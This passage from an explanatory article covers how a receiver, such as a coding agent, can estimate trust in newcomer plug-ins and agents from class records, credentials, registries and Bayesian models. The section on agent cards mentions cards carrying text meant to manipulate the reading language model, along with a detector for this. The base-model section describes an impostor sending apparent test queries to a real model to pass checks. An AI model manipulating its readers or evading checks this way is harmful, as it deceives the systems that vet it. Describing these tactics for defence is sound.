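In simulations, receivers that used tags earned significantly more in their early lives than receivers that had to wait until they could build stereotypes. The tag users needed to try a variety of partners, because otherwise they quickly settled on the best ones and later trained their stereotypes on inaccurate data about the rest. The simulated sources could not fake tags, but where sources can fake them, the method is unusually easy to fool. If a source copies the receiver's tags, the receiver gives it the same rating it gives itself.

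### What each kind of evidence costs an impostor

An impostor can describe itself as a member of the group for only the price of a place to publish the description. A receiver that accepts such descriptions as proof of membership should assume that the share of impostors will rise until they no longer gain by posing as members.

The harder an observable trait is to acquire or imitate, the better it shows that a newcomer belongs to the class. In the earlier example of a computer in Tokyo looking for a backup partner, a machine in London could pretend to be in Hong Kong only by being online during Hong Kong's hours, and then it would serve the purpose anyway. Signing releases is a much weaker sign, because a thief can start signing tomorrow. Account age falls somewhere in between, because nobody can speed it up, but one person can open a hundred accounts and let them age together.

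A signed credential is harder to fake because only the holder of a secret key can compute the digital signature for a given document, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Forging a signature is impractical, so an impostor has to get the credential from the issuer, steal a key or buy a real member's identity. How hard this is depends mostly on how careful the issuer and the members are.

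A newcomer has no reputation to lose, unlike an established publisher, which would lose future business if it were caught cheating. A deposit gives an impostor something to lose, though it doesn't prove that the newcomer belongs to the class. Suppose a thief expects to make $500 from a password-stealing plug-in, and the registry catches 80% of such plug-ins and confiscates the deposit. The deposit has to exceed $500 / 0.8 = $625 before the theft loses money on average.

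*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice. The agent compares the future income from staying honest with what it could take immediately by cheating, before restarting from a penalised position. A deposit makes cheating less attractive, but it can also make honest work more expensive and change how much effort an honest agent makes.

That expense can be large, because a registry that cannot tell theft from an honest bug will confiscate deposits for both. At a failure rate of 4%, an average member that supplies 50 plug-ins will have two bad ones, and if the registry catches 80% of them, the member forfeits about $1,000. Deposits suit cases where the receiver is worried about dishonesty and somebody can prove it, but they are a poor way to keep out careless publishers.

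### Identity, membership and standards

A credential can support one of three claims: who the source is, that it belongs to a class, or that it met a standard. The publisher in the plug-in case might support them with a signature made with its own key, an entry in the registry's list of members, and a certificate from a security audit. A receiver can have conclusive proof of one claim and no proof of the others. For example, the key may prove that the same publisher sent two plug-ins, even though the registry doesn't list that publisher as a member.

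The newcomer's only link to the registry's record is its claim to be a member. The audit certificate puts the newcomer in a different class, publishers that passed the audit, which has its own record. The certificate covers only the version the auditor examined, which may be last year's.

How much a standard is worth depends on the test behind it. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a reputation system that records how strong each check was. Static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) ranks lowest, followed by automated tests and then hostile review by experts. In the paper's example, one agent has succeeded at 92% of 500 debugging tasks, checked by automated tests, and another at 85% of 30 security audits, checked by experts. The system would rank the second agent higher for a security audit of a contract handling $10 million.

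The ranking seems sensible for this job, but Chishti and colleagues have not tested the system and leave open how to measure the strength of a check. They suggest that an agent with little strong evidence could put up a larger deposit.

### The issuer's admissions and expulsions

If a registry admits anyone who fills in a form, its signature proves only that someone applied. How much to trust a newcomer with a credential therefore depends on whom the issuer admits and whom it expels, and admissions and expulsions affect the estimate differently.

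Suppose a registry admits nine honest publishers and one thief each month, and the honest ones stay for 20 months. If it expels thieves after two months on average, it has about 180 honest members and 2 thieves at any time. If it takes a year, it has 12 thieves. Expelling them sooner cuts their share of the membership from about 6% to 1%.

But the newcomer is one of this month's ten, so its chance of being a thief is 10% either way. If thieves' plug-ins are sound 20% of the time, the chance that the newcomer's plug-in is sound is 0.884, the same as with impostors, even though the newcomer is a genuine member with a genuine credential. Expulsion improves the record of the members who remain, which makes it a worse guide to new members unless the threat of expulsion also discourages thieves from applying. A receiver can correct for this by looking at the first plug-ins of every publisher the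 registry ever admitted, including those it later expelled.

When an issuer expels a member, it also has to revoke the member's credential. The issuer's old signature on the credential will still verify, so the receiver needs to check a current list of revoked credentials or ask the issuer each time.

### Agent cards

Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google released in April 2025, lets agents from different organisations find and call each other. An agent describes itself in an "agent card", a file at a standard address on its web domain. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 cards, so public use was still small.

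Version 1.0 of the protocol defines 14 fields for a card. The eight required fields include a name, a description and a list of skills. The signature and the organisation behind the agent are optional. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an unsigned card still conforms to the specification. A receiver that fetches the card over a secure connection can tell which domain it came from, but domains are cheap, so this is little evidence of who is behind the agent.

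When a card has a signature, the receiver puts the card's text into a standard form and checks the signature against it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the receiver gets the key for this check from a key set whose address comes with the signature. An impostor can also publish a key set and use it to produce a valid signature. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore recommends that the receiver have a policy on which issuers it accepts, how it obtains their keys and what happens after a revocation.

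A valid signature from a known key proves that the key's holder signed this card and that nobody has altered it since. The skills, the description and any claim to belong to a group are still unverified. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that a correctly signed card can contain false claims, or text meant to manipulate the language model that reads it.

The SECCARD checker looks for such manipulation. With the best language model tested as its judge, it caught 97.0% of the attacks inserted into real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On synthetic cards, the detection rate ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% depending on the model. SECCARD is useful against suspicious wording, but it would probably miss a false claim of membership written in plain, consistent language, so the receiver has to check that claim with the registry.

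### ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single party controls. It defines three registries, for identity, reputation and validation. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed the standard in August 2025 (*ERC-8004*, 2025), and it has run on Ethereum's main network since January 2026. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reported in September that it was still a draft.

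The Identity Registry gives each agent a token that points to a registration file with a name, a description and the addresses of the agent's services. The blockchain proves who holds the token and which file goes with it. The standard, published by Ethereum, states that it cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

Receivers can confirm some claims in the file by checking the records of the domain or name that the agent claims. Pinata, which provides tools for these registrations, describes a check in which the verifier fetches a file from the claimed domain and looks for an entry naming the agent. ENS, a naming service for Ethereum, accepts an agent's claim to a name only if the name's record confirms that agent. Receivers should apply the same rule to classes and require the registry's list to name the publisher, since a publisher can name any registry it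 likes.

Registration is weak evidence that an agent belongs to a class. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared a service. Among the 98,702 agents with a usable description, the 50 most common texts covered 77.3%. A receiver that grouped agents by their descriptions would mostly be grouping copies of a few templates.

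Agents can be grouped by the account that registered them, which the blockchain proves, but their operators may have nothing else in common. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with the platform Nookplot had received 6,975 new identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

The Reputation Registry proves that a particular address posted a particular score. An agent's owner and authorised operators cannot rate it, but any other address can, including a second one belonging to the owner. Reviewers do not have to prove that they dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of faking or destroying a reputation between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain. Reviews can include a proof of payment, which Singh considers much stronger evidence than a bare score. A receiver building a class record from this registry should start with the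 reviews that include one.

The Validation Registry would record independent checks of an agent's work, scored from 0 to 100, which comes closest to a claim that the agent met a standard. In April 2026, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* listed the registry on test networks only. Singh reported in September that the registry's developers had withdrawn it for rework, so an agent that wanted such a check had to arrange it with a particular provider. A separate Ethereum draft, ERC-8126, describes how a provider would verify a registered agent. The provider has to take the details from the agent's own registration file, so the check starts with how the agent describes itself.

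### Signed build provenance

Package registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python, let publishers attach signed build provenance, which states which source repository a package came from and which automated process built it. The build service certifies the process, so the publisher cannot simply type in a famous project's name.

If the receiver trusts the build service, the statement proves the link between the package and the repository. An impostor that copies a well-known publisher's name and logo will fail this check, because its package came from a different repository. The receiver still has to know which repository belongs to the real publisher.

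Provenance doesn't show whether the code in the repository is any good. A thief can build a malicious package from a public repository of its own and get flawless provenance for it. The same applies if somebody breaks into an honest publisher's repository and changes the code before the build. For the coding agent, provenance is good evidence that a plug-in belongs to the class "built from this organisation's repositories". How far to trust that class depends on its record.

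### Developer and base-model labels

A receiver can verify an agent's developer from outside more easily than the language model the agent runs on. The developer can sign the agent's card or list the agent on its own site, and the receiver can check either. This proves that the developer vouches for the agent, but not that the agent still runs the developer's code, since the operator may have changed the agent's instructions or tools.

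*InterSAGE (2026)* proposes an identity card signed by a global registry. The card's identifier is derived from the agent's developer, its code package and the setting in which it runs. This would tie the label to the agent more tightly, but the card's reliability would still depend on how the registry confirmed those details before signing.

An agent's base model is harder to check because A2A treats agents as potentially opaque to one another, and agent cards have no standard field for the model. A developer in the discussion thread on *ERC-8004* called this a big gap, since agents can behave very differently depending on their model. *Agent-to-Agent Finance (2026)* argues that an agent's identity should include its model or software version, along with its operator and service address.

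A receiver could send test questions and compare the answers with those of the model that the agent claims to use. This makes the model an observable trait, but an impostor can fake it by sending anything that looks like a test to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. Random checks on ordinary work would make this riskier for the impostor, but they would require a reliable way to recognise a model from its answers.

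Stronger proof has to come from the system that runs the model. Singh describes secure hardware that can attest which code it executed, and cryptographic proofs that a specific model produced a specific output. The cryptographic proofs offer the most assurance but currently require the most computation. Either method would make impersonation much harder, at least where agents' operators are willing to use it.

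Even a proven label may cover agents that behave differently. Singh notes that a model update can change an agent's behaviour overnight, so the receiver needs to know both the model's name and its version. Specifying the version narrows the class, and a version released last week will have few records.

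## Estimating what the class record says about one member

Once the receiver has chosen the registry as its class and confirmed that the newcomer is a member, it still has to turn a thousand results from twenty other publishers into a probability for the newcomer. It also needs a rule for updating that probability as the newcomer's own results arrive.

### A base rate worth two observations

A receiver that knows nothing about a source can start by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Once it has seen r good results and s bad ones, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next one will be good:

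(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

This is the success rate the source would have with one extra good result and one extra bad one. The receiver's beliefs about the rate form a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on the parameters r + 1 and s + 1. The curve narrows as results accumulate.

In StereoTrust, Liu and colleagues apply this formula to a group's pooled results. For the registry, that gives 961/1002, or 95.9%. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents maintain. The protocol starts every new agent at 0.5 and limits the influence of agents with few interactions. This is cautious, but it does not use what is already known about similar agents.

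Subjective logic, a method of calculating with uncertain opinions, lets the receiver start from a base rate a instead:

P = (r + 2a) / (r + s + 2)

The source still gets two imaginary results, but now 2a of them are good, where a is the fraction of good results. In the stereotype model of Burnett, Norman and Sycara, the value of a comes from the model tree.

Suppose a newcomer has delivered one good plug-in and three bad ones. If its class has a base rate of 0.9, the estimate is (1 + 1.8)/6, or 0.467. With a base rate of 0.5, it is 2/6, or 0.333. After ten good plug-ins and thirty bad ones, the two estimates are 0.281 and 0.262, so the class hardly affects the result.

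The number 2 is a convention that makes the formula agree with the earlier one when a is 0.5. It does not depend on the class, so the class record always counts as much as two observations of the newcomer, whether it contains ten results or a million, and whether the members of the class are all alike or completely different. A newcomer from the registry starts at 0.96 and falls to 1.92/3, or 0.64, after one bad plug-in.

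Teacy, Luck and colleagues (2012) make a related objection to the stereotype model in *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation*. The model does not account for how few observations the receiver's opinion of a past partner may be based on, and it gives no measure of uncertainty for the base rate it produces.

### Estimating the spread within a class

How much weight to give the class record depends on how similar the members are. If every publisher in the registry has nearly the same success rate, the class record describes the newcomer well, and one bad plug-in is probably bad luck. If publishers vary widely, the newcomer's own results soon become the better guide. A hierarchical beta model estimates this variation from the members' records.

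The model has two levels. At the lower level, each publisher has its own success rate, and its plug-ins succeed or fail independently at that rate. At the upper level, the publishers' rates follow a beta distribution with a mean m and a concentration k, so its two parameters are km and k(1 − m). The variance of the rates, which measures the within-class spread, is

V = m(1 − m) / (k + 1)

A large k means that members are alike. Given m and k, the estimate for a newcomer is

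P = (r + km) / (r + s + k)

This is the subjective-logic formula with k in place of 2. The class now weighs as much as k observations, and the receiver can work out k from the record.

To do so, it has to separate real differences between members from luck. Suppose each member has n results. If all members had the same underlying rate, chance alone would give their observed rates a variance of about m(1 − m)/n. The receiver calculates the actual variance of the observed rates and divides it by that figure. If the ratio is D, a simple estimate of k is

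k = (n − 1)/(D − 1) − 1

When D is 1 or less, chance explains all the variation, and there is no sign that members differ.

For twenty publishers with 50 plug-ins each and a mean rate of 0.96, chance alone would produce a variance of 0.000768 between their rates, which is a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. If the observed rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is 0.0025, D is about 3.3 and k is about 21. The class record then counts as much as 21 of the newcomer's own plug-ins, and one failure lowers the newcomer's estimate from 0.96 to 0.92, whereas subjective logic would lower it to 0.64.

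The spread also affects how the receiver should average members with records of different lengths. A member with n results should get a weight of roughly n/(n + k) in the class mean. If k is very large, the weights are proportional to n, which is the same as pooling all the transactions, as StereoTrust does. If k is very small, every member gets about the same weight, as in REGRET. In the earlier example of one publisher with 500 sound plug-ins and nineteen with one bad plug-in each, pooling gave 96% and REGRET the equivalent of 5%. With k = 2, the weighted mean is about 14%. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on the spread within the class, which has to be estimated from data.

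### Two registries with the same success rate

Two registries can have the same 960 sound plug-ins in 1,000 and still call for different treatment. In what can be called the even registry, each of the twenty publishers has 48 sound plug-ins out of 50. In the mixed registry, nineteen publishers have 50 sound out of 50 and one has 10. (A real record as regular as the even registry's would look suspicious, because chance alone should scatter the counts by about 1.4 either way.)

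Suppose first that the receiver takes these records at face value, as if they gave the publishers' exact success rates and the exact mix of publishers. A newcomer to the even registry has a rate of 0.96. A newcomer to the mixed registry has a 95% chance of being a publisher that never fails and a 5% chance of being one that succeeds a fifth of the time, so its first plug-in is sound with probability

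0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.96

Then the first plug-in turns out to be bad. In the even registry every publisher produces an occasional bad plug-in, so the estimate stays at 0.96. In the mixed registry only bad publishers produce them, so the estimate drops to 0.20. Subjective logic gives 0.64 in both cases, which is too low for the even registry and far too high for the mixed one.

For any class with a known mean and spread, whatever the shape of the distribution, one failure changes the estimate from m to

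m − V / (1 − m)

V is zero in the even registry and 0.0304 in the mixed one, where dividing it by 1 − m, which is 0.04, gives a drop of 0.76. Because of this division, the same spread causes a larger drop in a class with a high success rate. Failures are rare there, so a few bad members can account for most of them.

The difference between the registries also matters before anything has gone wrong, if the receiver plans to take 50 plug-ins from the same newcomer. The expected number of failures is two in either registry. In the even registry, the actual number will usually be close to two, with only about a 1.4% chance of more than five. In the mixed registry, there is a 95% chance of no failures and a 5% chance of about 40. A receiver that can tolerate a handful of bad plug-ins but not 40 needs to know which registry it is dealing with, and it can't learn that from the 96% figure.

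The shape of the distribution matters as well as its variance. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021), a survey, notes that Bayesian models can treat a distribution's parameters as unknown but don't define its form, so the designer has to choose it. A beta distribution fitted to the mixed registry has k of about 0.27 and correctly estimates 0.20 after one failure. But if the newcomer's next plug-in is sound, the fitted model's estimate rises to 0.55. A receiver that knew there were only two kinds of publisher would stay at 0.20, because the good kind never fails.

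### Members as the sample size

The face-value calculation treats the share of bad publishers in the mixed registry as exactly 5%. But the receiver has seen only twenty publishers, and one of them was bad. If it starts by treating every share of bad publishers as equally likely, the formula from the start of this section applies to publishers instead of plug-ins. The expected share of bad ones is (1 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 2/22, and the probability that the newcomer's first plug-in is sound becomes

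1 − (2/22) × 0.80 = 0.927

The expected failure rate has risen from 4% to 7.3%. StereoTrust's pooled estimate of the success rate barely changes, to 95.9%, because it counts a thousand observations even though the evidence covers only twenty newcomers.

The estimate is also much less certain than the plug-in count implies. With twenty publishers as different as those in the mixed registry, the standard error of the success rate is about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a thousand independent plug-ins. The receiver learns about as much about the class mean from the whole record as from 25 plug-ins by 25 different publishers. The registry's thousand records passed the Chernoff test for a large enough class earlier, but that test assumes independent results, and 25 independent results are far too few to pass it.

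Another 50 plug-ins from each of the twenty known publishers would hardly help the receiver predict how good the twenty-first will be, because they would mostly refine its estimates of those twenty. Results from new publishers reduce that uncertainty much faster. Still, a receiver that had seen only one plug-in from each publisher couldn't tell the even registry from the mixed one, however many publishers it had tried, because both would produce one failure in 25. It needs many publishers to estimate the class mean and several results from each to estimate the spread.

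The even registry's record is also less reassuring than it looks. If 14% of its publishers were bad, a random sample of twenty would include none of them about 5% of the time. Suppose the receiver allows for a bad kind of publisher with a 20% success rate, again treating every share of them as equally likely. After seeing none in twenty, it expects 1/22 of publishers to be bad. Its estimate for a publisher's first plug-in is then 0.925, almost the same as in the mixed registry, and one failure lowers the estimate to 0.59.

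So the estimate stays at 0.96 after a failure only if the receiver is nearly certain that no such publishers exist. Twenty records can't establish that, but knowing why the members are alike might, such as knowing that the registry's staff build every plug-in from source and test it themselves.

### HABIT

Teacy and colleagues built a trust model called HABIT (Hierarchical And Bayesian Inferred Trust). Its lower level, a "confidence model", describes how one source behaves towards one observer. Its upper level, a "reputation model", describes how this behaviour varies across sources, and it can use witness reports as well as the receiver's own experience. Members with longer records influence the class estimate more, because the receiver is less uncertain about them.

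HABIT can handle outcomes beyond good and bad by replacing the beta distribution at its lower level with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta to more than two categories. A receiver could therefore record plug-ins as sound, buggy or malicious, and track incompetence and dishonesty separately.

Teacy and colleagues tested two kinds of upper level. One uses a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and, like the hierarchical beta model, estimates the members' average behaviour and how far individuals deviate from it. It can work with a few well-known members, but it fits some classes badly. A Gaussian with the mixed registry's mean and spread would put about 40% of publishers above a success rate of 100%. Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian can take impossible values but say this causes few problems in practice because their method never draws values from it directly.

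The other kind is a Dirichlet process, which does not assume any particular shape. It treats the newcomer as either a copy of some known member or something new. Each of the N known members gets a weight of 1/(c + N), and the possibility of something new gets c/(c + N), where c is a constant the designer chooses. When the newcomer produces results, the weights shift towards the members whose records make those results likely.

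With c = 1, each of the registry's twenty publishers starts with a weight of 1/21. In the mixed registry, one bad plug-in raises the weight on the bad publisher from 5% to 48%. The possibility of a new kind of publisher gets 30%, and the nineteen good publishers share the remaining 22%. The table compares the resulting estimates with those of the simpler methods, assuming the receiver starts with no opinion about any publisher's rate.

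| Method | First plug-in, either registry | After one failure, even registry | After one failure, mixed registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class record at face value | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Subjective logic with a = 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| HABIT with a Dirichlet process, c = 1 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

HABIT distinguishes the registries without the false certainty of the face-value method. Its first estimate is lower because it allows for unfamiliar publishers and for errors in the known publishers' rates. Choosing a larger c would lower it further.

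In some of their simulations, Teacy and colleagues had a receiver judge a source using only its experience of other members of the source's class. Their charts cover classes with 7 or 20 known members. As evidence of similarity between members grew, all versions of HABIT did significantly better than a receiver that ignored the class record, and they did no worse when there was no such evidence. BLADE, an earlier Bayesian model used as the benchmark, gained nothing because it doesn't use the behaviour of other members. The headline result, that HABIT was up to twice as accurate as BLADE, is for the full set of simulations, most of which also supplied witness reports about the source.

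They also tested HABIT on real data from 50 web servers hosting news sites around the world, which they treated as one class. They recorded how long each server took to answer requests sent every minute for three to four days. The receiver saw 10 or 50 response times from each of several servers and had to predict the response time of another. The class record alone lowered the error. Reports about the server itself helped more, especially those from a computer on the receiver's own network, which brought the error close to zero. The Gaussian version needed at least five known servers before it could use the class record.

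These results support using a class record when nothing else is available, but they are weak evidence for modelling the spread. The comparison was with a receiver that ignored the record, and Teacy and colleagues don't report how well a plain average of the members would have done. For a newcomer's first artifact, a plain average may do almost as well, as the two registries show. The spread matters most once the newcomer has a few results, and the experiments didn't test that case. Teacy and colleagues reasoned that HABIT handles direct experience the same way as BLADE. That is true for direct experience on its own, but the two models combine it with the class record differently.

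The simulated classes were also fairly uniform. The similarity settings in the charts correspond to k values of 7 and 20 in the beta model, compared with 0.27 for the mixed registry. The test on real data didn't involve deception, because web server operators had no reason to disguise slow servers as fast ones.

### Newcomers who differ from established members

All these models treat the newcomer as one more random draw from the population that produced the known members. This assumption held in HABIT's tests because the source being judged came from the same simulated population, or the same list of 50 servers, as the others. A real newcomer may come from a different population. The registry's first twenty publishers may have been enthusiasts, while later ones may join to benefit from the good name the enthusiasts built. Some newcomers may also have taken a new identity to escape a bad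 record.

Teacy and colleagues suggest grouping sources by their number of past transactions, so that newcomers form a class of their own. If many new names belong to whitewashers, the class will have a worse record, and the receiver will trust new names less. Honest newcomers also lose trust, but only in proportion to the harm that newcomers as a class have done. Because many newcomers are legitimate, Teacy and colleagues prefer this to an older proposal that every newcomer start with the lowest possible rating.

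For the registry, this means looking at each publisher's first plug-in. Suppose 16 of the 20 known publishers had a sound first plug-in. The estimate for a newcomer's first plug-in is then 17/22, or 0.77, instead of 0.96. The lower figure might reflect inexperience, but the receiver needs the right probability for this plug-in whatever the reason. But each publisher has only one first plug-in, so this record grows slowly. A receiver with very few first plug-ins may do better to include later ones at a lower weight.

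### Records that contain only survivors

Expulsions make a registry's record a poor guide to new arrivals, and they also hide how much publishers differ. Suppose the mixed registry expels its bad publisher and deletes that publisher's results. The remaining nineteen have 950 sound plug-ins out of 950. If the receiver still allows for bad publishers, their expected share falls from 2/22 to 1/21, and the estimated chance that a new publisher's first plug-in is sound rises from 0.927 to 0.962. Worse, the receiver no longer has any evidence that bad publishers exist, so it may not allow for them at all.

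A receiver can create the same bias through its own choices. If it stops using a publisher after one bad plug-in, it will see many results from good publishers and very few from bad ones. A publisher with a 20% success rate would supply an average of 0.25 sound plug-ins before its first failure. In the mixed registry, the receiver's record would then contain about 950 sound plug-ins and one bad one. The pooled success rate would be 99.9%, even though one publisher in twenty is bad and a newcomer's first plug-in fails 4% of the time.

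Counting publishers instead of plug-ins reduces this error. The receiver would see that one publisher in twenty had failed on its first or second attempt, although it couldn't tell from one failure how bad that publisher was. A hierarchical model works better here than pooling because it treats a publisher with a short record as a separate member with an uncertain failure rate. The model can't account for publishers whose results somebody has deleted, so the receiver needs the registry's full list of past admissions or has to assume that the missing publishers did badly.

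### A different task

The record may also come from a different kind of work. The registry's thousand plug-ins might be mostly colour themes, while the newcomer offers a password manager. HABIT can estimate how well results on one task predict results on another. The receiver treats its observations of themes as if they came from a separate witness, then checks whether publishers that make good themes also make good password managers. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, one agent uses search engines to find text and another uses them to find images, and engines that are good at one may tend to be good at the other.

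This works only if enough members have done both kinds of work. If just two of the registry's publishers have made both themes and password managers, the receiver can't learn from them how quality in one relates to quality in the other, because a straight line fits any two points exactly. The newcomer must also have a record in one of the tasks, such as some themes the receiver can use to predict the quality of its password manager. If it has made nothing, the receiver has only the class's record for password managers, and if that record is short, a long class record for themes can't make up for it.

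## Deciding whether to admit, and on what terms

The coding agent needs more than an estimate of 0.96 to decide whether to install the plug-in. Four failures in a hundred may be acceptable for a colour theme but far too many for a program that handles passwords. The decision also depends on what the receiver gains from a sound plug-in, what it loses from a bad one, and what else it could do.

### The admission threshold

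Let p be the probability that the plug-in is sound, B the gain from a sound one and L the loss from a bad one. Installing it unchecked has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)L. If refusing is worth nothing, the receiver should accept when this value is positive, which means when

p > L / (B + L)

Suppose a sound plug-in saves the receiver $10 of work and a bad one costs it $500. The threshold is 500/510, or about 0.980. The registry's 0.96 is below that, so the receiver would lose an average of $10.40 on each plug-in it installed.

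Refusing may also have value. In *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2011), an agent delegates a task only if the best available arrangement is better than abstaining, and abstaining can mean delegating a less risky task for a lower payoff. If the coding agent could write the code itself for a net gain of $4, the threshold would rise to 504/510, or 0.988.

### Inspecting first

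Suppose an inspection costs $5, catches 90% of bad plug-ins and never rejects a sound one. The expected value of inspecting the plug-in and installing it if it passes is

0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 0.10 × 500 − 5 = 9.6 − 2.0 − 5 = 2.6

The receiver should therefore admit the plug-in with inspection, which lowers the threshold for admission from 0.980 to 0.917. With the lower estimate of 0.927, which allows for how few publishers the receiver has seen, admitting it this way is worth only about $0.60.

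The table shows the expected value in dollars for three sizes of loss.

| Loss from a bad plug-in | Unchecked, p = 0.96 | Inspected, p = 0.96 | Unchecked, p = 0.927 | Inspected, p = 0.927 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| $500 | −10.4 | 2.6 | −27.2 | 0.6 |
| $2,000 | −70.4 | −3.4 | −136.7 | −10.3 |

At 0.96, the receiver does best to skip inspection if the loss is below about $139, to inspect if it is between $139 and $1,150, and to refuse above that. At 0.927, the boundaries are about $76 and $585.

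The quality of the inspection also matters. With a loss of $500, it has to catch at least 77% of bad plug-ins to be worthwhile at 0.96, and at least 88% at 0.927. The expected value falls to zero if the inspection wrongly rejects 27% of sound plug-ins at 0.96, or only about 7% at 0.927.

An inspection can catch most bad plug-ins and still miss the most harmful ones. Suppose three quarters of bad plug-ins have bugs that cost $100 and the rest steal passwords at a cost of $1,700, so the average loss is still $500. An inspection that catches every bug and 60% of the thefts also catches 90% of bad plug-ins. But all the plug-ins it misses steal passwords, so the expected value at 0.96 falls from $2.60 to −$2.20. The receiver should weight each kind of failure by its cost when judging an inspection.

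### Restricted permissions

Restricting what a plug-in can do reduces the harm it can cause. If it runs without access to passwords or the network, a bad one might cost $100 instead of $500. The threshold for installing it unchecked then drops to 0.909, and at 0.96 installing it this way is worth $5.60, more than with full access and an inspection. Restricting access to passwords doesn't help with a password manager, which needs them to work.

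*ZitPit* (Taylor, Brousseau and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no decision with a series of permissions. When a coding agent first encounters outside software, the system might let the agent download it but not run it. Further permissions allow the agent to unpack the files, build the software without network access, test it without secrets such as keys, and finally run it on a protected machine. The tests also provide information about the software, although some malicious programs do nothing harmful until they are out of the test environment.

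The published evaluation of ZitPit mostly measures speed. Across five code repositories, the median request took 433 to 1,062 milliseconds when sent directly to the source and 32 to 44 milliseconds when ZitPit answered it from approved copies on disk. Speed matters because developers bypass slow controls, but the measurements don't show how much harm the permissions prevent. Control over npm and PyPI packages was still only planned.

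*The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) proposes that institutions set minimum requirements for each class of artifact according to the authority it will receive. The paper includes a preregistered plan to test the proposal but no results.

### Probation limits

A probation limit caps what a newcomer may supply before its own record counts. The receiver accepts fewer bad plug-ins before finding out that they are bad, although the first one is as likely to be bad as it would be without the limit. How useful the limit is depends on how much the members of the class differ in quality.

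Suppose a newcomer offers 50 plug-ins and the receiver inspects none of them. If it installs all 50 at once, the expected value is −$520 whether the newcomer comes from the even registry, where all publishers fail 4% of the time, or the mixed one, where 95% never fail and 5% usually do. Now suppose the receiver takes one plug-in at a time, learns the result before taking the next, and stops at the first failure. In the mixed registry, a good publisher supplies 50 sound plug-ins worth $500. A bad one supplies a quarter of a sound plug-in on average before a failure that costs $500. The expected value becomes

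0.95 × 500 + 0.05 × (2.5 − 500) ≈ $450

This is much better than inspecting all 50, which is worth $130. The same limit is useless in the even registry, because the receiver learns nothing about the publisher from a failure there, and each unchecked plug-in still loses $10.40 on average. In the mixed registry, the first plug-in also loses $10.40 on average, but it is worth taking because its result helps the receiver tell which kind of publisher it is dealing with.

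The calculation assumes that results arrive quickly. If a theft takes a month to discover and a bad publisher supplies ten plug-ins a month, about eight bad ones will be in use before the receiver finds the first. The limit should therefore apply to the number of plug-ins whose results are still unknown. A thief can still evade the limit by behaving well until it ends.

### Random inspection

Inspecting only a random share of plug-ins is hard to justify when their results are independent. If plug-ins have a success rate of 0.96 and the receiver inspects a share q of them, each plug-in is worth −10.4 + 13q on average. This value rises with q, so it is highest when the receiver inspects every plug-in.

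Sampling makes sense when one plug-in is evidence about others. Suppose the receiver picks five of the newcomer's 50 plug-ins at random, inspects them for $25 and rejects the whole batch if any of them fails. A bad publisher from the mixed registry passes only if the inspection finds nothing wrong with any of the five, which has a probability of (1 − 0.8 × 0.9)⁵, or about 0.2%. The batch is worth about $448 to the receiver, who gets nearly as much as under the probation limit without having to wait for results. In the even registry, five sound plug-ins are almost no evidence about the other 45.

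The receiver has to choose which plug-ins to sample, since a dishonest publisher would submit its best work. Random checks may also discourage carelessness, because the publisher can't predict which ones the receiver will open.

### Deposits

A deposit makes theft less likely. It can also reduce the receiver's loss, but only if the receiver gets the money. If the receiver keeps a $500 deposit when it proves fault, and it can do so 80% of the time, its average loss falls from $500 to $100. This has the same effect on the threshold as the restricted permissions.

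*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes how agents could use deposits when they hand tasks to one another. The agent doing the work puts money into escrow before it starts. The work counts as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of people or agents decides it. An error found after the period ends lowers the agent's reputation, but the agent keeps its deposit. This arrangement works well for bugs that show up quickly, but is much weaker against a thief who can wait for the period to end and has little reputation to lose.

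### Delays

Waiting makes harm less likely by giving other people time to find a fault. Software developers call this a cooldown, which *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) defines as a configurable delay before a tool automatically adopts a new package version.

The case for cooldowns draws on a small sample. *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that William Woodruff examined ten attacks on software packages and found that eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week. He estimated that a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one. *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) objects that nobody can know whether this would hold if everyone waited. A universal delay still works if scanners find the attacks, but if victims find them, it mostly postpones the discovery. *Quoting GitHub Changelog* (Willison,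 2026) reports that GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits by default until a release has been on its registry for a minimum period.

A delay is less useful for judging newcomers. Nesbitt describes attackers who take over an existing package and wait for automated tools to pull the bad version into thousands of projects, where somebody is likely to notice it. A newcomer's plug-in may have no other users, and if nobody looks at it during a week's delay, the coding agent learns nothing from waiting. The delay may also make the plug-in useless to the agent, which needs it for its current job.

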